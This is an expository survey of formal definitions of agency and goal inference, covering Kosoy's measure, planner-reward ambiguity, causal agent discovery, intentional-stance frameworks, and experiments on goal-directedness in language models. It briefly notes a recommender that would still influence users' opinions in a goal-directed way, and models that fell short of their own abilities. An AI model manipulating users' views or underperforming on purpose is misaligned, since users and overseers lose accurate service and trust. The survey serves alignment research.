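Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, evaluate an agent's source code instead of treating its policy as a separate object, because the code determines what the agent does. They also compare the agent with a baseline distribution over policies, ξ, which has to be chosen in advance. *PreDCA*, a summary of a talk by Kosoy about a proposed alignment method, gives the measure in this form, where G is the agent's program:

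g(G | U) = −log Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G)], with π drawn from ξ

The probability is the share of random policies that do at least as well as G. With logarithms to base 2, an agent has a g of 10 if one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as it does, and a g of 1 if half of them do.

This version is closely related to the earlier one if ξ favours short programs. A policy with a 10-bit program then has a probability of roughly 2^−10, so if it matches the agent, g can't be much more than 10. But many longer programs may also match the agent, and their combined probability can lower g further. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists several such variants and leaves open how closely they agree.

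The complexity of the goal is no longer part of g. *PreDCA* subtracts it afterwards, so an agent's agency with respect to U is g(G | U) − K(U).

### A probability for each utility function

The proposed method requires an AI to work out what its user wants. According to *PreDCA*, whose writer warns of possible misunderstandings of the talk, Kosoy gives each utility function this probability:

Pr[U] ∝ 2^−K(U) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G)]

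This is the same as making Pr[U] proportional to 2^(g − K(U)). Each extra bit in the goal's description halves the goal's probability, and each extra bit of success doubles it. Suppose a robot with a 40-bit program goes to a door by following the left-hand wall, and there are three candidate goals.

| Goal | K(U) | Share of random policies that do as well | g | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
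| Reach the door | 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 32 | 0.86 |
| Reach the door along the left-hand wall | 12 | 1 in 16,384 | 14 | 4 | 0.11 |
| Do exactly what this robot does | 40 | 1 in 2^40 | 40 | 1 | 0.03 |

The third goal fits the robot perfectly, but its length offsets its success. This result depends on the baseline, ξ. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 moves, each left or right, and ξ assigns equal probability to every sequence of moves. Only one in 2^1,000 sequences would match the robot's exactly, but the goal would still take only 40 bits to describe, so its weight would be 2^960. The rule excludes tailor-made goals only if ξ also assigns higher probability to short programs. Kosoy and Appel avoid this problem by recommending a simplicity prior for ξ.

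The factor 2^−K(U) acts as the prior over goals. It is the same kind of simplicity weight that Orseau and colleagues give to utility functions, as MacDermott and colleagues note. The other factor takes the place of the likelihood, but it isn't the probability of the behaviour given the goal, since it is always at least 1 and a probability is at most 1.

Some cases still amount to Bayes' rule. Suppose there are eight equally likely policies, no two of which do equally well on any goal. If the agent's policy is the k-th best for a goal, k of the eight do at least as well, so the factor is 8/k. An observer would reach the same posterior by assuming that agents choose their k-th best policy with probability proportional to 1/k, which means choosing the best policy 37% of the time and the second best 18% of the time. This is a choice model, like softmax and ε-greedy, but based on ranks.

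The equivalence fails when policies tie. If a goal only separates four good policies from four bad ones, the factor is 2 for each good policy and 1 for each bad one, so the average is 1.5. For a goal that ranks all eight policies without ties, the average is 2.72. A proper likelihood would have the same average for every goal, since the probabilities of the eight policies must sum to 1. The rule therefore gives goals with finer rankings up to 1.8 times as much weight in this example, in addition to the weight they get from their simplicity. With infinitely many policies and no best one, the average can be infinite, in which case no choice model of this kind exists.

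Pr[U] serves as a posterior, describing an observer's uncertainty about an agent's goal given the agent's program, but it is an exact Bayesian posterior only under special conditions. In 2016, Caspar Oesterheld had already proposed a Bayesian rule for inferring preferences from a physical system. A strictly Bayesian rule needs the probability of the system given each utility function, which requires an explicit assumption about how goals produce systems. Kosoy's rule needs only a ranking of policies and a baseline, but using them assumes that the agent is unusually good at getting what it wants.

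### Splitting a person into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann challenge the idea that simplicity can identify an agent's goal. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skills and biases. A pair is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows π and the environment perfectly, so watching for longer cannot help.

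Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π. Three degenerate pairs are especially simple:

- The indifferent pair combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always produces π.
- The greedy pair gives a reward of 1 for doing what π would do and 0 for anything else. Its planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward.
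- The anti-greedy pair reverses the sign of that reward, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The degenerate pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. A short program can recover π from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. A short program can also build each degenerate pair from π, so these pairs are not much more complex than π.

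The true pair is probably more complex, because it has to say which of a person's actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. In the experiment they cite, the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's planner would have to include such details. People also disagree about what is rational, both between cultures and within them, so π alone does not seem to supply this information. This half of the argument is a conjecture with supporting evidence, whereas the other half is a proof for any reasonable programming language. (The proof needs that condition because one could design a language in which the true pair has a one-symbol description.)

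If the policy π takes 1,000 bits to describe, a degenerate pair takes 1,010, and the true pair takes 1,100, then a simplicity prior favours the degenerate pair over the true one by a factor of 2^90. Both pairs predict the same behaviour, so no observation can change that ratio.

Even if the degenerate pairs could be excluded, a fourth rival would remain. It combines the true reward, with its sign reversed, and a planner that reverses the sign again before planning. This pair is about as simple as the true one, but it implies that the person hates everything they seem to want, so an AI that acted on it would do serious harm. Observing the person in more environments can help resolve the ambiguity between rewards that remains when the choice model is known, but it may not resolve this one.

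### Other kinds of simplicity

Counting computing time does not necessarily exclude the degenerate pairs. The greedy planner looks inefficient because it checks every possible action and runs π each time to calculate the reward. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a planner with access to the reward function's source code can recognise the function's special form and run π just once. The indifferent pair does not have this inefficiency.

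Limiting the complexity of only one part doesn't work either, because the greedy pair has a very simple planner and the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it wouldn't exclude a pair that combines two of them. Using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest can divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

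Looking inside the agent is more promising. In an example from their appendix, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house, which he can beat only with one unlikely hand. She calls. She may want money and have calculated that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have inferred from his confidence that he holds the better hand. Her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites, and so are her beliefs about who will win. Her algorithm would reveal which explanation is right if one of its variables were labelled as the probability of winning and the observer could tell whether it came from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but the variables in a human brain are not labelled.

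### Does a high g exclude the degenerate pairs?

Kosoy argues, against Armstrong and Mindermann, that behaviour can reveal a utility function. Her measure excludes their counterexamples if the person is good at pursuing the true goal. We can return to the 1,000-bit policy and let the agent's prior be ζ₀.

| Pair | Which policies do as well on its reward | Approximate g |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | All of them, including the shortest | 0 |
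| Greedy | Only those that act as π does | 1,000 − 1,000 = 0 |
| Anti-greedy | All of them, including the shortest | −1,000 |
| True reward reversed | Nearly all of them | Below 0 |

The measure g succeeds where a simplicity prior on planner-reward pairs fails because g has no separate planner. With a pair, any failure to achieve a goal can be explained by a suitably perverse planner, whereas a goal scores well on g only if the policy achieves it better than simple policies do. Requiring a high g is one of the extra assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs, so the measure is consistent with their theorem. They call such assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others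 are being irrational.

This assumption can still give the wrong answer for someone with a consistent bias. Suppose a woman wants to be healthy but buys sweets whenever she sees them at the till. The goal "be healthy" takes 20 bits to describe and gives her a g of 30, while "be healthy but have sweets" takes 25 bits and gives her a g of 45. Kosoy's rule assigns them weights of 2^10 and 2^20, favouring the second by about a thousand to one. The woman might say that the sweets are a weakness and not part of what she wants. The rule treats any regular weakness as a preference if adding it to the goal raises g by more than it raises K(U).

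Kosoy doesn't expect the method to find a meaningful goal for every system, and gives a rock as an example of one without a clear utility function. She expects the inferred goal to become stable only as g grows without limit. Her first conjecture about uniqueness in that limit was that if AIXI would follow the same policy for two utility functions, the functions must be locally equivalent, which roughly means that they agree up to scale and a constant near each possible history. A reader asked about changing the utility of outcomes far from anything the agent does, such as a strange Go position that never arises in its games. Kosoy agreed that this was a counterexample, since the agent's policy may remain optimal if the utility is set to zero after an action it never takes. She suggested that a modified conjecture might still be true.

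An AI meant to help someone may not need their exact utility function, since different utility functions may recommend the same behaviour. Kosoy had earlier explained that she aimed to produce behaviour that serves the unknown goal well. But *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges that the goal can presumably be inferred almost perfectly only when g is unlimited, and an agent with unlimited g already acts optimally, so an assistant cannot improve on what it does. People have a finite g and could use the help, but errors in inferring their goals might cancel the benefit of pursuing those goals more effectively. To address this, Kosoy proposes giving the assistant some advantage over the person, such as faster computation.

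## Definitions that use no probabilities over goals

Two groups of definitions don't use the weights over candidate goals that Kosoy's rule requires. Causal definitions are based on whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Consistency definitions are based on whether an observer can describe a system, without contradiction, as having beliefs and acting well on them.

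### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

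In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has probability p = 0.75 of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and the mouse cannot see it. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by reaching the right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left, with total probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30.

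The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on its causes. The mechanism is the mouse's decision rule for the choice, p for the position, and q for getting the cheese. Pushing the mouse left once changes only its position on that occasion, but changing the ice for every trial changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about the change and adapt. The experimenter therefore waits until the mouse's behaviour has settled before measuring its decision rule.

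To find out what the mouse cares about, the experimenter also cuts some of the causal links.

| Change | Link cut beforehand | Does the mouse's rule change? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | None | Yes, from right to left |
| Ice usually reverses the choice (p = 0.25) | None | Yes, from right to left |
| Ice usually reverses the choice (p = 0.25) | From position to getting the cheese | No |
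| Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | From choice to position | No |

The mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. In the third row, it gets the cheese equally often wherever it ends up, so it no longer has a reason to care about the ice. In the fourth row, the mouse can no longer influence where it ends up, so the location of the cheese makes no difference to its rule.

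Kenton and colleagues call the link from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's rule "terminal". A terminal link must remain when the experimenter cuts off everything downstream of the variable (here, nothing is downstream of getting the cheese), and must disappear when the mouse's choice has no effects.

The procedure uses two algorithms. The first draws a causal graph of all the variables, including the mechanisms. For each pair, it holds everything else fixed, varies one variable and checks whether the probabilities of the other change. It then uses cuts like those in the table to find the terminal links. The second algorithm turns the result into a diagram of decisions and utilities. A variable is a decision if a terminal link leads into its mechanism, and a utility if one leads out of it. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal links belong to the same agent. In the mouse example,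 the mouse's choice is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and the position is neither. A plain chain of physical causes has no terminal links, so the algorithms find no agent in it.

A small change to a mechanism may not change the mouse's choice. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.6, choosing to go right still gets the cheese 55% of the time, so the mouse has no reason to switch. The experimenter therefore has to be able to set the mechanisms to extreme values.

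Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. These include that agents respond optimally to every change and do not switch between equally good rules for no reason. Another assumption, that only decisions have terminal links leading into their mechanisms, comes close to assuming the definition. The theorem shows that the procedure can find the agents in a system made of ideal agents and ordinary causes, but not that everything that adapts in this way should be called an agent.

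### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, and the room will get colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater cools the room, they would have built a thermostat that switched it on when the room was hot. The thermostat together with its design process is therefore an agent.

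The same goes for most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once training ends, the policy is frozen and will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects, although training under those effects would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them. But the definition often does not count the finished system itself as goal-directed, whereas MEG can score that system directly.

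The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model had no variable for the cheese, the procedure would label the mouse's position as its utility. In actor-critic learning, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts their reward. The procedure identifies the actor as an agent that seeks high predictions and the critic as an agent that seeks accurate ones. A coarser model of the same system contains a single agent that seeks reward.

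The diagram can be wrong when the assumptions fail. If a person and a robot have the same utility, the procedure treats them as one agent. It also misses an agent that can affect its own utility only through another agent's reaction to its policy, which is roughly how a threat works.

A content recommender shows how the method can help in practice. Earlier work had proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that such models are usually built from data on past users. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the data would change, which would change the model and then the recommender's policy. By their definition, the recommender would therefore still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

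### Yes or no

Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt helped write *Discovering Agents* and later helped develop MEG. MacDermott and colleagues object that the causal definition does not specify what makes a variable a mechanism, so the modeller has to label the mechanisms by hand. One can describe the same mouse with or without those labels, and the procedure finds an agent only in the labelled version. They also object that the verdict is all or nothing, although Dennett's view allows degrees of agency, and that the procedure is theoretical rather than readily applicable.

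Repeated trials partly answer the objection about labels. A mechanism is something that stays the same long enough for the system to learn about it. But the modeller still has to decide how long that is, which might be an afternoon for a mouse and several years for the designers of a thermostat.

The objection about degrees is harder to answer. The algorithm draws a link whenever two probabilities differ at all. A mouse that goes right 51% of the time before the cheese moves and 49% afterwards would get the same diagram as a mouse that switches completely, although the correctness theorem covers only the second mouse. A mouse that avoids cheese would also get that diagram, because it too changes its rule when the cheese moves. The diagram shows what the mouse's behaviour depends on, but not whether the mouse wants more or less of it.

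The causal definition deals well with the triviality problem. If a mouse always goes right out of habit, a utility function that rewards going right fits its behaviour perfectly. But a mouse with that utility function would start going left if the experimenter rewarded left instead, and this mouse keeps going right. The definition rules out such tailor-made goals because they imply adaptation that doesn't happen. However, the observer has to experiment, because watching the mouse in one setting would not reveal the difference.

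Kenton and colleagues raise this point against Orseau's test for distinguishing agents from devices, which considers only what a system actually does. They suggest that the test might mistake the rock for an agent. The rock is a poor example because "stay put" is about as simple as a device can be, so the device mixture should predict its behavior very well. The objection is stronger for a system that succeeds by accident and follows a rule that takes a long time to describe.

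### Internal states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo ask what a system's internal states could mean. Their system is a machine whose current state determines its output, and each input then moves it to a new state, possibly at random. They compare the machine with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose state the agent cannot see directly and has to infer from signals.

An interpretation assigns to each internal state m a belief ψ(m), which is a probability distribution over the hidden states of the POMDP. It has to meet two conditions:

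- When an input moves the machine from m to m′, ψ(m′) is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives, starting from ψ(m) and taking account of the action and the input.
- The machine's output in state m is the optimal action for an agent with the belief ψ(m).

Biehl and Virgo propose the term "agent" for a machine together with a POMDP that it solves in this sense. The machine is thus an agent relative to a particular decision problem.

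In the worked example, the internal state is a single number, m, which represents the probability that the world is in hidden state 1 rather than hidden state 2. The machine takes action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Sondik showed in 1978 that this rule is optimal for this problem. Suppose m is 0.1, so the machine takes action 1. This action leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 from state 1 and 0.5 from state 2, so the probability of state 1 becomes 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47. The machine then receives a signal that has probability 0.2 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. Bayes' rule gives 0.094/(0.094 + 0.318) = 0.23, and the machine's own formula also changes m from 0.1 to 0.23. Since 0.23 is above the threshold, the machine takes action 2 next.

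These beliefs must be consistent but don't have to be true, and the machine never observes the rewards. The machine's origin doesn't matter either, so a finished thermostat can qualify without its designers.

However, the definition does not allow mistakes. The walker in the corridor randomly steps the wrong way one time in ten. To produce these steps, the machine must move at random between states with different outputs. But after any input that is possible under the interpretation, all the states the machine might move to must represent the same posterior, and the definition allows only one optimal action for each belief. Therefore, neither the walker nor a coin-tosser solves any POMDP.

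Deterministic machines have the opposite problem, because each solves at least one POMDP. Let the hidden state be a copy of the machine's internal state, and let the reward be 1 for doing what the machine does in that state and 0 for anything else. The machine's beliefs are then certain, they update correctly because the input determines the next state, and every action it takes is optimal. The definition does not exclude this construction, so the triviality problem recurs.

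### Beliefs and desires in one object

McGregor and colleagues ignore the system's internal states and assume that the observer knows its full policy. They pair the policy with a "teleo-environment", an environment that also produces a success signal. The system has no access to this signal, and its goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once.

If the policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, an observer may attribute to the system the belief that the world works as the teleo-environment specifies and the desire to succeed in it. McGregor and colleagues call this combination of belief and desire a normative-epistemic state. Changing the goal means changing the whole teleo-environment, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning the observer usually knows the environment and infers only the reward.

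McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment. They construct an environment that produces success with probability 3/4 at every step, as long as the system has so far done exactly what the policy prescribes. After any departure, success becomes impossible. A system that departs at the first step has had one chance of success and fails with probability 1/4, while one that departs at the tenth has had ten chances and fails with a probability of about one in a million. The original policy is uniquely optimal because only it is certain to succeed. The definition therefore attributes a goal to a policy just as fully when departing from the policy would barely reduce the chance of success.

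A random policy can also be optimal, but it is never the only optimal policy, because it is a mixture of other policies and at least one of them must do as well as the mixture. For example, in a world where success never occurs, every policy is equally good.

This changes when the system has limited abilities. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle from game theory about an absent-minded driver on a motorway with endlessly many identical exits. The driver wants to take the second exit but cannot remember whether any have gone by. A driver who always exits or never exits is certain to miss it. One who exits with probability x succeeds with probability (1 − x) × x, which is highest at x = 1/2. Among drivers without memory, tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the uniquely optimal policy, although it succeeds only a quarter of the time. The framework can thus represent some kinds of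 imperfection by treating a system as optimal when it does the best its limits allow.

### Value-laden filtering

Filtering is Bayesian updating about a situation that keeps changing. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an observer can attribute a normative-epistemic state to a fully optimal system now, the observer can attribute an updated version of that state after the next action and input. The update uses the action, the input, and the assumption that success has not yet occurred. The system does not observe that success has not occurred, and the assumption may be false. They call the update value-laden filtering because of this assumption.

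McGregor and colleagues give an abstract example, retold here as a story about a sailor who needs at least one distress call to reach the coastguard. The first call gets through with probability 0.9, but the sailor hears nothing either way. A second call would be heard only on channel A if the first got through, and only on channel B if it failed. The sailor should use channel B, because this makes it certain that at least one call gets through, while channel A leaves the probability at 0.9. The best policy is therefore the same as for a sailor who is certain that the first call failed, even though an outside observer with the same information would still think it 90% likely that the call had succeeded.

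Ordinary updating can therefore make an optimal system look irrational. In a numerical example from the second paper, a system always takes action 0, which is certain to bring success eventually. After the first success, further successes require action 1. After one step, ordinary updating gives a probability of 3/4 that success has already occurred. Under those beliefs, the probability of a future success is 13/16 if the system keeps taking action 0 and 15/16 if it switches to action 1. Keeping to action 0 then looks like a mistake, although a second success is worth nothing to the system.

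The observer can avoid this by redescribing the teleo-environment so that success can occur only once. The same policies remain optimal, and ordinary updating on actions and inputs then works. Even value-laden filtering doesn't fit the absent-minded driver. After passing one exit, a driver with the updated beliefs should take the next exit with certainty, but the actual driver tosses the coin again.

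Value-laden filtering updates probabilities about the world in which the system acts. The observer attributes both these probabilities and a goal to the system from the start. In the corridor example, by contrast, the observer was unsure of the walker's goal, and each step changed the probabilities of A and B. In value-laden filtering, the observer already knows the whole policy and so learns nothing about it from watching the system act. If ten normative-epistemic states fit the policy, the observer can update all ten, and none becomes more likely than the others.

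### Four walkers compared

Suppose place A can be at either end of the corridor and stays there long enough for a walker to learn where it is. The definitions then classify four walkers as follows.

| Walker | Adapts when A moves | Solves some POMDP | Uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learns where A is and always goes there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
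| Learns where A is and steps towards it 90% of the time | Yes | No | No |
| Tosses a coin | No | No | No |

The two right-hand columns separate deterministic walkers from random ones, not walkers with goals from walkers without them. The consistency definitions are more useful when there is already reason to regard a system as an agent, because they specify the beliefs, including any false ones, that it would need for its behaviour to make sense. McGregor and colleagues suspect that a better account of bounded rationality might show which attributions are worth making.

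The causal definition sets a more natural boundary, but it classifies the second and third walkers the same way, so it does not measure how reliably a walker pursues A. It can distinguish two candidate goals only if they would require different policies in some experiment. If no available experiment meets this condition, the definition provides no basis for judging one goal more likely than the other.

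## Looking for goals in trained agents

Mark Xu's conjectures are about trained systems, so experiments on these systems can support or undermine the conjectures. If he is right, a trained agent that reliably behaves as if it has a goal should contain a representation of the goal and a process that pursues it. A theorem from 2025 establishes the presence of a world model, which a planner would also need.

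### A world model in the policy

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of many-step goals must have learned how its environment works. They assume the environment is an MDP without rewards that has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the whole state, and its deterministic policy takes the history and a goal as inputs.

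A simple goal is to be in certain states, or to take certain actions, now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of up to n simple goals, or a choice between several such sequences. Richens and colleagues assume that, for every goal of this kind, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. If δ is 0.2 and the best policy succeeds 90% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. They do not assume that the agent maximises utility or was trained in a particular way.

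An observer who can give this agent any goal and see how it acts can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most:

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P and δ are both 0.5, the error is at most 0.14 when n is 51 and 0.03 when n is 1,001. So even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if its goals are long enough. Its model may still be inaccurate for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound at n = 51 is about 0.009, nine times the probability itself.

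The observer gets these estimates by having the agent choose between two bets. Suppose that a step left from an icy square succeeds with probability 0.7, which the observer doesn't know. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: start by going left and then have at most k of ten later attempts at that step succeed, or start by going right and have more than k succeed. The probability of at most six successes is 0.35, and the probability of at most seven is 0.62. An optimal agent therefore starts by going right if k is 6 and left if k is 7. From this switch at seven out of ten, the observer can infer that the probability is about 0.7.

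Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee, but the average error was low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, provided that δ is below 1/2. For deterministic agents that see the whole state, goals with only two alternatives are enough.

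The agent "contains" a model only in the sense that its policy determines the transition probabilities. An infinite table with a move for every goal and history, like the one Ngo discussed with Shimi, would contain a model in this sense without planning. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the agent uses the model to plan. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, makes a similar point about an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which leaves open whether and how the agent represents the model internally. One of Cifuentes's cases suggests that the proof's goals require little planning. In it, an agent that can observe nothing can pursue them optimally by choosing the right first move and then wandering at random, though it may be unable to tell when it has achieved a goal.

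Richens and colleagues infer an agent's world model from its policy and a goal that the observer supplies, so their theorem is not evidence that the agent has an inner goal. Inverse planning instead infers the goal from the policy and a world model.

However, the theorem is relevant to Xu's disagreement with Shimi about far-sightedness. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next step, its policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. Pursuing goals over many steps therefore takes knowledge that a short-sighted agent doesn't need. This supports Shimi's view that far-sightedness is partly a matter of internal structure, at least if we count what a policy encodes as structure.

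### How fully a model pursues the goal it is given

The measure by Everitt and colleagues, which compares a model's performance with the best its capabilities allow, also takes the goal as given. In symbols, it is:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π′] − E[R_π₀])

Here R is the total reward on the task, π is the model's policy, and π₀ acts at random. The maximum is over all policies π′ with the same relevant capabilities as the model.

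The maximum is the hard part to estimate. Everitt and colleagues use tasks they can break into parts, and test the model on each part separately. All the tasks involve three to five blocks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, name the two towers closest in height | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
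| Plan and execute | Choose the two towers and also build them | The same, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so a careful model should measure each block several times. In the separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. They then simulate the larger task 10,000 times, each time adding errors drawn from this record to the true heights and stacking the two blocks that seem tallest. The average result shows how well the model would do if it measured as carefully as it can. In the tasks that involve building two towers, a random action replaces the model's choice 20% of the time, and irrelevant Wikipedia text appears 20% of the time.

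The eight models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each attempted every task 30 times for each number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Both seemed to score slightly below 1 on the information gathering and combined tasks, but the difference was too small for the researchers to be certain.

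Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, which is taller than any block could be.

The scores measure how fully a model uses its abilities, not how skilled it is. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they built as well there as in a separate test of building. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly in the separate test but no better than the others in the full task, so their scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance on the information gathering task, but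 it still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

In these experiments the instructions state the goal, so nobody infers it or weights a set of candidate goals. A low score is therefore ambiguous. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. A model that measures each block once might be putting little effort into building the tallest possible tower, or full effort into building a fairly tall one quickly. Because the score depends only on behaviour, it can help identify systems to which Xu's conjectures apply, but it cannot show whether those systems have an inner goal.

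*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) looks for the goal in the plans that newer models write while playing Risk, a board game about conquering territory. Gemini explicitly mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, compared with 3.1% for Claude, 1.4% for Kimi and 0.4% for GPT-5.1. Gemini's share rose from 39.8% when it held fewer than ten territories to 100% when it held 20 or more. Across all the models, players gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when they explicitly mentioned the objective and 4.1 on other turns.

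That difference is weak evidence that stating the goal helps. Gemini probably wrote most of the plans that mention the objective, so the comparison is largely between Gemini and the other models. A player who is close to winning also has more reason to mention victory and may find it easier to take territory. A model can pursue an objective without writing it down.

### A map in the activations

Arghal and colleagues studied both the internals of GPT-OSS-20B and its moves through grids. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide, with six obstacle densities ranging from open floor to a maze without loops. The model made ten attempts at each grid, and a run ended if it took one and a half times as many steps as the shortest route. They compared the model's moves with those of an optimal policy.

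The model moved optimally 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Its accuracy was 100% on open floor and 67% in full mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the useless key, compared with 76% in the same grids without it.

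To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations just before and just after it reasoned about its move. They trained a small neural network, the probe, to predict what a square contained from these activations and the square's coordinates. Using activations from before the reasoning, the probe was right about 70% to 75% of the time, while a linear classifier never did better than 39%.

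The resulting map was blurred. On the largest grids, the probe labelled the true goal square as the goal 87% of the time, but only 7% of the squares it gave that label were correct, according to a poster by Arghal and colleagues. This means it labelled about a dozen squares per grid as the goal. The probe's single best guess was exactly right on 80% of the smallest grids and 20% of the largest, though on average it was less than two steps from the goal.

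The activations also contained information about the route. A second decoder predicted the model's next move correctly 42% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66% of the time from those after it. From the earlier activations, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a low standard, since routes often continue in a straight line. Overall accuracy in recovering the map fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. The researchers suggest that the model's representations had shifted from the layout of the grid towards the next action.

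### Mistakes on the model's own map

A wrong move may be sensible if the model is mistaken about where things are. Arghal and colleagues therefore worked out the best moves on the decoded map and checked how many of the model's wrong moves were among them.

| Grid width | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
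| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The decoded map accounted for 58% of the mistakes on average, ranging from 88% in grids with few obstacles to 37% in full mazes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

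This is a reasonable way to separate beliefs from goals, but the result is less clear than it looks. At every width, the true grid accounts for more of the model's moves than the decoded map does, averaging 87% against 83%. We would expect the opposite if the model acted on the map that the probe recovered. A fair test would also compare the 58% with how often a random wrong move suits the decoded map.

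The researchers attribute this to using only the best guess for each position, which hides the model's uncertainty. When they allowed three, five or ten possible positions for the model and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid. Part of this improvement is automatic, however, because more moves count as optimal when more positions are allowed, just as adding candidate goals can raise the highest MEG but never lower it.

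All these grids were fully visible. When Arghal and colleagues hid distant squares, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. A much stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, made the same mistakes except walking into walls. The researchers therefore left hidden grids for later work. Fully visible grids are a narrow test of Xu's conjectures, which may hold only in diverse environments.

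### From decoding to use

A probe may find information that the network never uses. For example, the prompt marks the goal square with a G, so the activations might contain the square's position even if the model ignored that information. As Levine explains, showing that a network uses a representation requires an intervention, such as replacing part of an activation with its value on a different input and checking whether the behaviour changes.

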